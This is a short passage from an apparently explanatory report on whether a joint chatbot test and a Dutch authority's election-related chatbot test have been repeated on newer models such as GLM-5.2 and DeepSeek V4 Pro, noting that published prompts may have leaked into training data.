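By early December, nobody was publicly known to have repeated the joint test on models released in 2026. An institute could run the same prompts on GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public, though the models might do well partly because they were trained on the published prompts. The Dutch authority's first test is harder to repeat exactly, because companies keep changing their chatbots and parties change their programmes before each election.
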